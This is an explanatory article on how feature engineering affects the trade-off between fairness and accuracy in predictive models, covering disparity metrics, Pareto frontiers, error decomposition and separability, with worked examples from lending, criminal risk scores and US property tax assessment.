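# Feature engineering and the fairness–accuracy trade-off: when the choice of features reduces disparity without losing accuracy

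## What is traded, and how a set of features can be changed

Feature engineering means choosing, measuring, constructing, coding or removing the information that a predictive model receives, before training. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use such models to help make decisions about people, and a model can be accurate overall while treating groups unequally. Reducing this disparity often lowers accuracy. Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in a survey of the field, describe this fairness–accuracy trade-off as inherent and cite many experiments that found it. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) noted in *Algorithm Design* that much less is understood about how the trade-off depends on the information available to the model. Some changes to the features reduce the disparity without lowering accuracy, while others have no effect or reduce it with the usual loss of accuracy.

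A feature is one piece of information about a person or case that the model receives as input, such as an applicant's income, a count of late payments or the result of a blood test. A person's features together make up a feature vector, X. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) starts from the fact that no procedure using only this vector can distinguish between people who share it. Suppose that 70 of every 100 applicants with the same vector would repay a loan. A lender who knows nothing else about them makes the fewest mistakes by lending to all 100, and is wrong about 30. Those 30 mistakes are part of the irreducible error, the error that the best possible model still makes with the given features. Another feature might reduce this error by splitting the 100 into people who nearly all repay and people who mostly do not.

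The sensitive attribute, A, is membership in a group, such as a race or sex, and analysts measure disparity between these groups. A developer can leave A out of the feature vector, and the law may require this, but other features are often proxies that carry information about A. Liang and colleagues mention purchase data, which can be used to classify gender almost perfectly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject leaving A out as a route to fairness, an approach called "fairness through unawareness", because of such proxies. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, tested a training method that lowers error and disparity together. They used the Adult Income dataset, which contains US census records and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. The method had no access to A, but the resulting model still approximately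 applied different cut-offs to the two groups.

### Measures of disparity

Write Y = 1 if a person truly has the outcome that the model predicts, and Ŷ = 1 if the person receives the positive decision. For a lender, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 that the applicant gets the loan. The base rate of a group is the share of its members who truly have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | A = a)

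The vertical bar in a conditional probability means "given". Base rates often differ between groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analyzed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

The selection-rate gap is the difference between groups in the share given a positive decision:

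P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. The true outcome, Y, does not appear in the formula.

Error-rate gaps compare people who have the same true outcome. Among people without the outcome, the gap in false positive rates is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0)

and among people with it, the gap in false negative rates is

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = 0)

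Hardt and colleagues used these quantities to define two criteria. Equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero. Equal opportunity requires only equal false negative rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group.

Calibration concerns scores. A model that gives each person a score S between 0 and 1 is calibrated if, within each group, a score of s goes with an outcome frequency of s:

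P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Of the applicants with a score of 0.8, in other words, 80% repay, whichever group they belong to.

With unequal base rates these requirements collide. Chouldechova shows how, with an equation that ties a group's false positive rate (FPR) to its false negative rate (FNR), its base rate p and its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a positive prediction who truly have the outcome:

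FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward County data, p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If a risk score had the same predictive value and the same false negative rate in both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS, the commercial score that these defendants received, has roughly equal predictive value across the groups at the usual cut-offs. The news organization ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend.

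One narrow exception is a PPV of 1, which makes the middle term zero and so the false positive rate zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for calibrated scores. The average score among people who have the outcome can be equal in both groups, and likewise among people who lack it, only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction. A developer has some choice over the features but none over the base rates.

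### Two groups of 100 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group 1, 50 applicants would repay, and in group 0, 30 would. A perfect predictor accepts exactly those 80 people. It makes no errors, so it has no error-rate gap, but its selection-rate gap is 20 percentage points.

The lender could close that gap by accepting 40 applicants from each group. It would then refuse 10 people in group 1 who would repay and lend to 10 people in group 0 who would not, making 20 errors in 200 decisions. Any equal number from 30 to 50 produces the same 20 errors, and any number outside that range produces more. Accepting 30 from each group, for example, means refusing 20 people in group 1 who would repay, and accepting 50 means making 20 bad loans in group 0. Accepting 40 from each group also creates gaps in error rates that did not exist before. The lender refuses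 20% of the applicants who would repay in group 1 and none in group 0, and it lends to 14% of those who would not repay in group 0 and none in group 1.

No feature can remove this conflict, because the predictor was already perfect. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved in general that under demographic parity the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates, however the model transforms the features. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by at most the group's error rate, because any difference requires misclassifying people. Demographic parity gives both groups the same selection rate, so the difference between their base rates can be no greater than the sum of their error rates. In the example, the error rates of 10% and 10% add up to 20%, so the lender who accepts 40 from each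 group has reached the minimum. The bound does not depend on the groups' sizes, so a low overall error rate is compatible with a very high one in a small minority.

Equalized odds is different, because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues count this as a merit of their criterion, since it gives decision makers a reason to collect better features. Better features can in principle eliminate an error-rate gap while improving accuracy, but they won't necessarily narrow the selection-rate gap and may even widen it. A lender who has no features and refuses every applicant has no gap in error rates or selection rates, but makes 80 errors.

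### The Pareto frontier

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) illustrates a trade-off with a company that has a fixed amount of steel and can build cars or planes. Some combinations need more steel than the company has, and others leave steel unused. The combinations that use exactly all the steel form a curve, along which building more planes means building fewer cars. For predictive models, the corresponding curve is the Pareto frontier, where neither accuracy nor fairness can improve without worsening the other. *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the frontier as the set of models that no other model dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as fair, and strictly better on one of the two.

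With perfect information, the frontier in the lending example is a straight line from no errors and a 20-point selection-rate gap to 20 errors and no gap, so each point removed from the gap adds one error. Frontiers on real data can bend sharply. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) reports that on the Bank benchmark dataset, most of the departure from equalized odds could be removed with little loss of utility, but the loss rose steeply as the departure approached zero. How much unfairness can be removed with little loss therefore depends on where along the curve a model starts.

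A model inside the frontier can become both fairer and more accurate with the features it already has. In Wilms and Heitz's Adult Income experiment, for example, the training method did worse than a simple threshold on logistic regression scores, even at its most accurate setting, where both groups should face the same cut-off. This happened because the method had learned a blurred cut-off where a sharp one was best. Wilms and Heitz proved that no decision rule based on the same feature vector can pass the frontier, whatever the technique. Moving the frontier requires changing the information available to the model. In the lender example, the best rule under demographic parity makes 80 errors with no features and 20 with perfect features. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019) proved in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* that, for calibrated scores, more informative predictions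 allow less disparity at the same usefulness to the decision maker.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, tried to measure the two kinds of shortfall separately: the distance between a model and the frontier, and the limit that the data impose on every model. On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, the best existing fairness methods already came close to the frontier, so a better algorithm could improve little on them. When the pattern of missing entries differed between groups, the limit became worse and the methods lost much of their effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that collecting data is the better remedy where a group's features are often missing. However, more data on a group will not help if the type of model fits that group badly.

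### No loss compared with what

A model far inside the frontier is easy to improve on, so a claim that a change reduced disparity with "no loss of accuracy" means little without a stated baseline. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, examined an algorithm that a large hospital used to choose patients for a program of intensive care management. It automatically enrolled the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores. Using data on 48,784 patients, they trained replacements that enrolled the same share and, like the original, did not use race. The replacements enrolled sicker Black patients and sicker White patients, and narrowed the gap between the two enrolled groups in the number of chronic illnesses. The hospital's algorithm had predicted the cost of care, while the replacements predicted illness. If the hospital had added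 a new blood test to the model's inputs at the same time, it could easily have credited the test with a gain that came from changing the target.

The most appropriate baseline for judging new features is the best model that a developer can train on the old ones. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, propose also comparing every method with the frontier, which they estimate from outcome probabilities and group labels alone. If the old model was already under a fairness constraint, beating it shows that the new features reduced the accuracy lost to fairness. To show that no accuracy was lost, the new model has to match the accuracy of the old model without the constraint.

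"Accuracy" needs the same care. Auerbach and colleagues require an improvement for each group, since average accuracy can rise while one group's falls. Liang and colleagues show that with some sets of features, the gap between the groups' error rates shrinks only if both groups end up worse off. Accuracy is also normally measured against recorded labels, which Cooper and Abrams point out can be systematically wrong, as when lenders marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters. They object to calling the trade-off inherent, because framing the problem as optimization treats fairness and accuracy as opposed from the start. This objection applies to the frontier if it is treated as independent of the particular features and labels used.

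### Four ways to change the features

A developer can measure something new about people, which gives the model information it lacked. This matters most where the existing features describe one group better than another. Liang and colleagues give the example of SAT scores, which predict college grades better for high-income students than for low-income students. New measurements can move the frontier outward, but they also have a drawback that is not reflected in the frontier. Cooper and Abrams criticize the habit of treating more data collection on marginalized people as an obviously reasonable remedy.

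A developer can replace a feature with a better measurement of the same thing. Pessach and Shmueli imagine an employer who hires on SAT scores, where disadvantaged candidates who score about 1100 perform as well as privileged candidates who score 1400, because they had a harder path to their scores. An employer who relies on the score will pass over capable people. Replacing it with a measure of ability that depended less on schooling and test preparation would make the feature set more informative, while a worse substitute would make it less informative.

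Feature selection and recoding use only the columns already in the data. The developer drops some, combines two into a ratio, or sorts ages into bands. These changes add no information about anyone, but they can bring a limited model closer to the frontier, for instance by supplying a ratio that a linear model cannot form by itself. Dropping or coarsening a useful column, however, can move the frontier inward.

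Finally, a developer can remove group information, either by deleting the sensitive attribute and its proxies or by altering the features until the groups look alike. Fair representation learning does this with a trained encoder, whose output should hide the sensitive attribute but keep what predicts the outcome. Discarding information cannot improve the frontier for someone who controls the whole model. Removing information is easier to justify when a regulator controls the inputs and a firm that cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. Even then, Liang and colleagues found that if the firm may use group membership, completely banning any other feature that matters to the decision leaves every such regulator worse off.

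Two alternative approaches keep the features fixed. Post-processing changes a trained model's scores or thresholds, often by group, to meet a fairness criterion. Constrained training fits the model under a limit or penalty on disparity, trading some accuracy for fairness during fitting. Neither approach can move beyond the fairness–accuracy frontier of the original features.

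## Why new information can ease the trade-off and recoding usually cannot

Whether changing the features can narrow an error-rate gap depends on where the gap comes from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is irreducible error. Bias comes from the type of model. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve stays wrong however much data the developer collects. Variance comes from which people happen to be in the training data.

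To define bias and variance exactly, imagine training the same type of model on many random training sets of the same size. The main prediction for a person is the average of these models' predictions, or the majority vote if the prediction is yes or no. Bias is the loss from using the main prediction instead of the best possible one. Variance is the average loss from using a single trained model's prediction instead of the main one. Write N, B and V for the averages of noise, bias and variance within a group. The expected error of group a is then

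N_a + B_a + V_a

and the gap between two groups is

| (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

Chen and colleagues proved this for the mean squared error, the share of wrong decisions, and the false positive and false negative rates. The split is simplest for squared error. For yes-or-no decisions, it needs extra weights because variance lowers the error where the main prediction is wrong. In those cases, a model that departs from the main prediction is right.

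A gap in bias means that the type of model fits one group worse, and a richer model may reduce the gap. A gap in variance often arises when one group has fewer people in the training data, so more data from that group should help. This gap is easy to overlook because, according to *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025), learning from a finite sample can raise one group's error and lower the other's while the overall loss hardly changes. A gap in noise means that the features predict the outcome less well in one group. Neither a richer model nor more data reduces this gap, so the developer has to measure something new.

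The formula also explains why a trade-off arises. The best possible model has no bias and no variance, so its gap between groups is the difference in their noise. If the noise differs, a model with the same features can close the gap only by departing from the best possible predictions for some people. Chen and colleagues point out that most fairness methods offset a difference in noise this way, by adding bias or variance. They consider this justified only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure further variables. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) argues similarly that if developers cannot raise accuracy for the worst-off group, they can equalize errors only by lowering accuracy for the others. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) shows that if two groups have the same average error, the overall error is at least the irreducible error of the group that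 is harder to predict. New information can lower this bound.

The three differences can also cancel out. Suppose group 0 has 6 points of noise and 6 of variance, and group 1 has 10 points of noise and 2 of variance. Both groups have an error of 12 points. With unlimited training data, the variance disappears, leaving errors of 6 and 10. Both errors fall, but the gap between the groups grows from 0 to 4 points.

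### Estimating noise, bias and variance

Variance is the easiest part to estimate, because a developer can retrain the model on resampled data and measure how much the predictions change. Noise is much harder, because nobody observes the best possible prediction, and without assumptions about the data no estimate is guaranteed to approach the true value. A developer can approximate noise by comparing each person with the most similar people in the data and counting how often their outcomes differ. Bias is equally hard to estimate on its own, but two models with the same features have the same noise, so a developer can estimate the difference in their bias.

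Chen and colleagues also trained models on larger and larger samples and fitted a curve to each group's error:

error with n training examples = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as n grows. The constant δ is the bias and noise that would remain with unlimited data. It is hard to estimate because the first term dominates at realistic sample sizes. If δ differs between groups, more data of the same kind won't close the gap. To decide what to measure instead, Chen and colleagues look for clusters of people for whom the gap is unusually large.

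### Experiments on income, hospital deaths and book reviews

On the Adult Income dataset, Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, without giving it anyone's sex. Its false negative rate, the share of people earning over $50,000 whom it missed, was 39% for men and 45% for women. Its false positive rate was 11% for men and 3% for women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. From fitted curves, they estimated that with unlimited data the gap in false negative rates would still be about 4 points, and the gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points.

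Noise may explain part of what remains, but estimates of it depend heavily on the method. A method that compares similar people put the irreducible error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. A method based on a statistical distance gave ranges of 0.1–4.0% for men and 0.1–2.7% for women, which overlap. Women's incomes in this dataset are also easier to predict, because only about 10% of the women earn over $50,000, compared with 30% of the men. A model that predicts "no" for every woman is therefore right about 90% of the time.

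The search for clusters identified managers and executives, among whom the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%, respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that a finer breakdown of managerial jobs could narrow the gap, but they did not test this.

Their second experiment predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. Error rates differed between ethnic groups, and base rates could not fully explain the differences, because Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different error rates. Among patients whose notes mainly concerned cancer, the error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other". More training data seemed unlikely to lower the error for every group of cancer patients, so Chen and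 colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed patient histories.

More features did not reduce the disparity in the third experiment, which predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 Goodreads book reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.36 for these and 0.22 for books by men. The fitted curves leveled off at almost the same value for both, so noise probably did not cause the gap. Using more words from the reviews as features reduced the error but not the gap. Adding reviews of women's books to the training data brought the error on them well below the error on men's books.

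None of these experiments added a new measurement about people, so they are better evidence that missing information contributes to the trade-off than that adding information eases it. Wang and colleagues tested the role of information by deleting it. In the Adult data, they erased each entry with a probability of 10% for men and 10%, 50% or 70% for women, then replaced the missing entries with the most common value. They did the same to the COMPAS data, erasing more entries for African-American defendants. The frontier worsened, and fairness methods could narrow the gap between groups only by giving up much more accuracy.

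### Separability

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, describe the same problem with a single number per group. Their "separability" measures how well the features distinguish people who have the outcome from people who lack it. Let P₀(x) be the share of people with feature vector x among those in the group who lack the outcome, and P₁(x) the share among those who have it. Separability is the Chernoff information between the two distributions:

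C(P₀, P₁) = − min over u between 0 and 1 of log Σₓ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. If they are identical, the sum equals 1 for every u, so C is zero. If they hardly overlap, nearly every product in the sum is small, so C is large. When half of the group has the outcome, the best classifier's false positive and false negative rates are each at most e^(−C).

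Dutta and colleagues assume that half of each group has the outcome, that the classifier may treat the groups differently, and that data are unlimited. They compare groups by the exponents in such bounds, which are larger when errors are rarer. If both groups are equally separable, the best classifier for each also satisfies equal opportunity, so there is no trade-off. If the disadvantaged group is less separable, its best classifier has the worse false negative exponent, and equalizing the exponents means using a worse classifier than necessary for at least one group. The developer can make the better-off group's classifier miss more qualified people. Alternatively, the developer can lower the cut-off for the disadvantaged group, which then has more false positives. (They also prove that the trade-off disappears if accuracy is judged on suitably chosen ideal data.)

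Equal separability does not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose that in one group a score follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for unqualified people and 2 for qualified people. In a second group, the only feature is a yes-or-no test that is wrong 10.2% of the time. Both groups have a separability of 0.5, but the best classifier misses 15.9% of qualified people in the first group and 10.2% in the second. Separability is therefore only an approximate guide to error rates. The noise in Chen and colleagues' formula is closer to what people experience, but harder to estimate.

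### When a feature adds information

Separability leads to an exact test for a new feature. Dutta and colleagues proved that adding a feature X′ to the existing features X raises a group's separability if and only if

I(X′; Y | X, A = a) > 0

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is zero when, among people in the same group with the same X, X′ has the same distribution for those with the outcome as for those without it. To add information, the new feature therefore has to distinguish between people whom the old features treat as identical. Correlation with the outcome is not enough, since a second credit score computed from the same records as the first may correlate strongly with repayment and still add nothing.

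The proof looks at what happens to the overlap when X′ splits up the people who share a vector x. Their contribution to the sum is multiplied by

Σ P(x′ | x, Y = 0)^(1−u) P(x′ | x, Y = 1)^u

where the sum runs over the values x′ of the new feature. This factor is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions of X′ are the same. Any difference between them therefore shrinks the overlap and raises C.

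A recoded column always fails the test. The ratio of debt to income, the logarithm of income and an age band are all calculated from the original columns, so people with the same x have the same value of the new column and the factor is exactly 1. Wang and colleagues rely on a more general result that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. If some procedure can produce one set of features from another, even using random numbers, then any error rates achievable with the produced set are also achievable with the original. Recoding can therefore leave the frontier for an unrestricted classifier where it is or move it inward, but cannot move it outward.

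A feature that passes the test need not improve the accuracy of the unconstrained model. Suppose that 200 applicants have the same feature vector and 150 of them would repay. A new feature splits them into two halves, with repayment rates of 65% and 85%. A lender who only wants to minimize errors lends to all 200 with or without the feature, and makes 50 bad loans. Now suppose that a fairness rule requires the lender to refuse 100 of them. Without the feature, the lender refuses people at random and makes about 100 errors: 75 refusals of people who would repay and 25 bad loans. With it, the lender refuses the riskier half and makes 80 errors. The feature therefore reduces the number of errors the fairness rule adds from about 50 to 30.

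### Why recoding still helps some models

These results concern the best possible classifier. Trained models also have bias and variance, and recoding can reduce both.

In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a single feature X predicts an outcome that on average equals 2X² − 2X + 0.1. X has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in group 0, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in group 1, which makes up 30% of the population. A linear model given only X cannot fit this curve, and it does worst at extreme values, which are more common in group 1. If the developer adds X² as a column, the same linear model can represent the curve exactly for both groups, even though X² contains no new information. More data could not have achieved this. Than proves that if a type of model cannot represent accurate predictions for a group, unequal performance can persist regardless of the amount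 of data or the training procedure.

The extra column does not reduce the error caused by noise. In the simulation, random variation in the outcome grows with X², so this irreducible error is more than 20 times as large in group 1 as in group 0.

Recoding can also reduce variance when data are scarce. Suppose a model estimates a default rate for each job title. Titles common in one group have 400 people each, while titles common in the other have 25. If the true rate is 50%, the estimates are typically off by 2.5 percentage points for the large titles and 10 points for the small ones. Merging four similar small titles into one with 100 people halves the typical error to 5 points. But merging discards information, and it may do more harm than good if the four titles have different default rates. In small samples, extra detail can make a model worse. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate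 classifier to each group in preliminary tests, both groups' error rates rose because each classifier had fewer people to learn from.

A developer can test whether recoding might help by comparing a simple model with a flexible one trained on plenty of data. If both have the same gap, the simple model's bias is probably not the cause, and recoding is unlikely to help.

### A worked example

Dutta and colleagues illustrate their results with exam scores. In the disadvantaged group, unqualified people have a mean score of 1 and qualified people a mean of 4. In the other group the means are 0 and 4. Half of each group is qualified, and all scores follow normal distributions with variance 1. For two such distributions with means a distance d apart, the Chernoff information is d²/8. This gives 3²/8 = 1.125 for the disadvantaged group and 4²/8 = 2 for the other.

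The best cut-off lies halfway between the means. It is 2 for the better-off group, where both error rates are 2.3%, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, where both are 6.7%. (The bound e^(−1.125) is 32%, so it is far from tight here.) A qualified person in the disadvantaged group is thus about three times as likely to be refused as one in the better-off group.

If the developer leaves the better-off group's cut-off alone and lowers the disadvantaged group's to 2, both groups have a false negative rate of 2.3%. But the disadvantaged group's false positive rate rises to 15.9%, and its average error rises to 9.1%.

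Now the developer measures a second feature, x′, in the disadvantaged group, with a mean of 1 for unqualified people and 2 for qualified people. Its variance is also 1, and it is independent of the exam score x among people with the same outcome. On its own, x′ would misclassify 31% of people. The best rule using both features accepts everyone for whom 3x + x′ is at least 9. The squared distance between the means is now 3² + 1² = 10, and the separability is 10/8 = 1.25. To match the false negative rate of 2.3%, the developer lowers the cut-off from 9 to about 7.7.

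| Disadvantaged group | False negative rate | False positive rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam score, best cut-off | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Exam score, matched cut-off | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Both features, best cut-off | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Both features, matched cut-off | 2.3% | 12.3% | 7.3% |

With the second feature, equal opportunity adds 1.6 points of average error instead of 2.4. But the resulting error of 7.3% is still above the original 6.7%, so the developer has not yet achieved fairness without losing accuracy. A slightly better feature, with means 1.18 apart instead of 1, would be enough. The best cut-offs would satisfy equal opportunity by themselves only if the means were 2.65 apart, which would raise the disadvantaged group's separability to 2.

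Equalizing refusal rates by matching the better-off group's rate also loses a lot of accuracy. The developer could instead raise the better-off group's cut-off to 2.5, so that 6.7% of qualified people in each group are refused. This would increase that group's average error from 2.3% to 3.7% without benefiting the disadvantaged group.

### When better information widens a gap

The second feature in this example covered only the disadvantaged group. Dutta and colleagues note that asking more of disadvantaged applicants may seem unfair to them, and that developers can always collect additional features for everyone. The effect on disparity then depends on how informative the feature is in each group. Without the feature, the best cut-offs leave a gap of 4.4 percentage points in false negative rates. If the feature separates the means by 1 in both groups, the gap narrows to 3.7 points. If it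 separates them by 3 in the better-off group and by 1 in the disadvantaged group, both groups have fewer errors, but the gap widens to 5.1 points, with false negative rates of 0.6% and 5.7%.

In a more extreme example from Garg and colleagues, a lender accepts applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.7. In group A the scores predict repayment perfectly, while everyone in group B has a score of 0.5. The lender accepts every applicant in A who would repay and nobody in B, although half of B would repay. Suppose that half of A would also repay, and that everyone in both groups had a score of 0.5 before the lender acquired the feature that identifies good borrowers in A. The lender would have refused everyone, and there would have been no gap of any kind. The new feature helps the lender and half of group A and harms nobody, but it opens a selection-rate gap of 50 percentage points.

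Liang and colleagues call a set of features group-skewed if one group has the higher error even under the algorithm that suits it best. In Garg and colleagues' example, which is group-skewed, no algorithm can bring the error in group B below 50%, so the only way to equalize the error rates is to make worse decisions about group A. A feature that is informative about group B would improve both accuracy and fairness.

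Garg and colleagues prove that more informative scores allow less disparity at the same usefulness. The theorem covers selection rates as well as error rates, but it has two conditions. First, the scores must become more informative within each group. Garg and colleagues construct a score that doesn't meet this condition, because it is more informative about the population as a whole but has lost all information about one group. Second, the lender must take disparity into account when choosing whom to accept. With 100 applicants in each group, the lender in the example could accept the 50 in A who would repay and 50 from B at random. If each acceptance counts as the probability of repayment minus 0.7, the lender gains 15 in A and loses 10 in B, for a net gain of 5. A lender who only maximizes profit has no reason to accept the applicants from B.

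Selection-rate gaps can widen even when a feature is equally informative about everyone. As predictions improve, each group's selection rate approaches its base rate, so a perfect predictor leaves a gap equal to the difference in base rates, as in the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants. Suppose that 60% of one group and 55% of another would repay, and that a lender accepts anyone more likely than not to repay. If the lender knows only each applicant's group, it accepts everyone and there is no gap, while perfect features create a gap of 5 points. If the base rates are 60% and 40%, a lender that knows only the group accepts everyone in the first group and no one in the second, and perfect features reduce the gap from 100 points to 20.

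## Adding features to property tax models and benchmark datasets

Property taxes provide a large test of whether better information improves accuracy and fairness together. In the United States, county assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and owners pay tax in proportion to that estimate. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Evelyn Smith, Emma Harvey and colleagues studied 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties. They consider a tax fair if it takes the same share of a home's value from every owner. In 98% of counties, the tax was regressive to some degree, meaning that owners of cheap homes paid a larger share than owners of expensive ones. This most affects non-white Americans, who are more likely to own lower-valued homes.

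### Why sparse data overtax cheap homes

Bribery and legal caps on yearly assessment increases have caused some of this regressivity, but Smith and colleagues attribute most of it today to poor data and models. A buyer can tour a home and hire an inspector, but an assessor usually cannot see the interior and relies on the exterior and on building permits.

Suppose two homes have the same recorded size, age and construction quality. One has rotting floors and sells for $150,000, while the other has a new kitchen and sells for $250,000. A model that receives only the recorded features must give both homes the same value, and $200,000 minimizes its squared error. At a tax rate of 1%, each owner pays $2,000, which is 1.33% of the cheaper home's price and 0.8% of the more expensive home's price. A feature for interior condition would let the model value the two homes differently.

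Smith and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by the average percentage difference between assessed value and sale price, which is 27% in this example. No single measure of regressivity is standard, so they used three. The price-related differential (PRD) is

PRD = average of (assessed value / price) ÷ (total assessed value / total price)

The two homes have ratios of 1.33 and 0.8, which average 1.07, and their total assessed value equals their total price, so the PRD is 1.07. Under assessors' professional standards, a PRD above 1.03 is regressive. The second measure, the log coefficient, is the slope of a regression of log(assessed value / price) on log(price), and is negative if the ratio falls as price rises. The third, the Suits index, compares cumulative shares of assessed value and sale value, starting with the cheapest homes. It is negative if, for example, the cheapest homes account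 for 10% of total sale value but more than 10% of total assessed value.

### Two experiments on US counties

Counties with more accurate assessments also tend to have fairer ones, but they differ from other counties in many other ways. Smith and colleagues therefore built their own valuation models for each county, trained them on past sales and tested them on the most recent year.

The first experiment compared two linear models. One received three property features, typically ones such as construction quality, square footage and number of stories. The other received every property feature available for the county, which added between 1 and 12 more features. Both also received the timing of each sale.

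In the second experiment, a random forest predicted sale prices from the county's existing assessed value and the timing of the sale. Another random forest also used Census data on the home's immediate neighborhood, such as education, income, age and unemployment, but not race or ethnicity. Smith and colleagues left out the 17 states that cap assessment increases, because assessed values there partly reflect the cap.

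| | More property features | Census neighborhood data |
|---|---|---|
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Both measures changed significantly | 908 (44%) | 238 (15%) |
| Accuracy and fairness both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other worsened | 1 | 9 |

Among counties where both measures clearly changed, trade-offs were very rare. But at least one measure did not change significantly in most counties, including 85% of those in the Census experiment. Some of these counties have few sales, which makes small changes hard to detect, and some gained only one or two features. A new feature also has to distinguish between homes whose old features are identical, and neighborhood data may add little where the existing assessments already reflect location.

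The nine counties with trade-offs in the Census experiment include some very large ones, such as Queens in New York and King County in Washington State, but the trade-offs were small. In Queens, the average error fell by 0.9 percentage points while the PRD rose by only 0.003. In Franklin County, Ohio, by comparison, the error fell by 4.4 points and the PRD fell by 0.016.

Homes that sell may differ from homes that do not, but the owners of both pay property tax. Smith and colleagues repeated the Census experiment in ten counties chosen at random from those with significant changes, this time giving more weight to homes in neighborhoods where few sell. The direction of the results changed in only one of 20 cases, but a fifth of the results were no longer significant. In Cheatham County, Tennessee, a clear gain in both fairness and accuracy disappeared.

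### Why accuracy and fairness usually improve together

More accurate assessments do not always make a property tax fairer. Correcting the assessment of a cheap home makes the tax less regressive if the home was overvalued and more regressive if it was undervalued. Smith and colleagues derived a formula for the net effect of these corrections.

Write s for the logarithm of a home's sale price and ŝ for the logarithm of the model's estimate. The log coefficient is then

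β = Cov(ŝ, s) / Var(s) − 1

It is zero for a perfect model, whose estimates vary with prices one for one. The mean squared error (MSE) contains the same covariance:

MSE = Var(ŝ) + (mean bias)² − 2 Cov(ŝ, s) + Var(s)

Mean bias is the average of ŝ − s. Var(ŝ) is the spread of the estimates across homes, which is different from the variance across training sets in Chen and colleagues' formula. Solving for the covariance and comparing model 2 with model 1 gives

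β₂ − β₁ = [change in Var(ŝ) + change in (mean bias)² − change in MSE] / (2 Var(s))

(The paper prints the bias term with the opposite sign, but its own expansion of the error leads to the sign used here. Raising every estimate by 10% cannot change how the ratio varies with price, so the changes in bias and error have to cancel out.)

A fall in error therefore makes the tax fairer unless the estimates also become much less spread out. That can happen when a developer reduces a noisy model's error by pulling all its estimates toward the average. Suppose log prices have a variance of 1, and a model without mean bias has estimates with a variance of 0.9 and a squared error of 0.5. Multiplying each estimate's distance from the average by 0.78 lowers the error to 0.46 but worsens the log coefficient from −0.30 to −0.45.

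Adding a useful feature normally widens the spread of estimates, because the model can distinguish between homes that previously had the same estimate. In the Census experiment, the new features tended to lower the estimates for cheap homes and raise them for expensive ones. Errors fell most for the cheapest and most expensive fifths of homes.

For the best possible model of log prices, the two goals cannot conflict at all. Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, show that even this model looks regressive if its features cannot explain all the variation in prices. Let R² be the share of the variation in log prices that the features explain. The best model has no mean bias, its estimates have a variance of R² Var(s), and its squared error is (1 − R²) Var(s). Substituting these into the formulas gives

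β = −(1 − R²)

If the features explain 80% of the variation, β is −0.2, and the ratio of assessed value to price is about 13% lower for a home that costs twice as much. If new features raise the share explained to 90%, the difference roughly halves, to about 7%.

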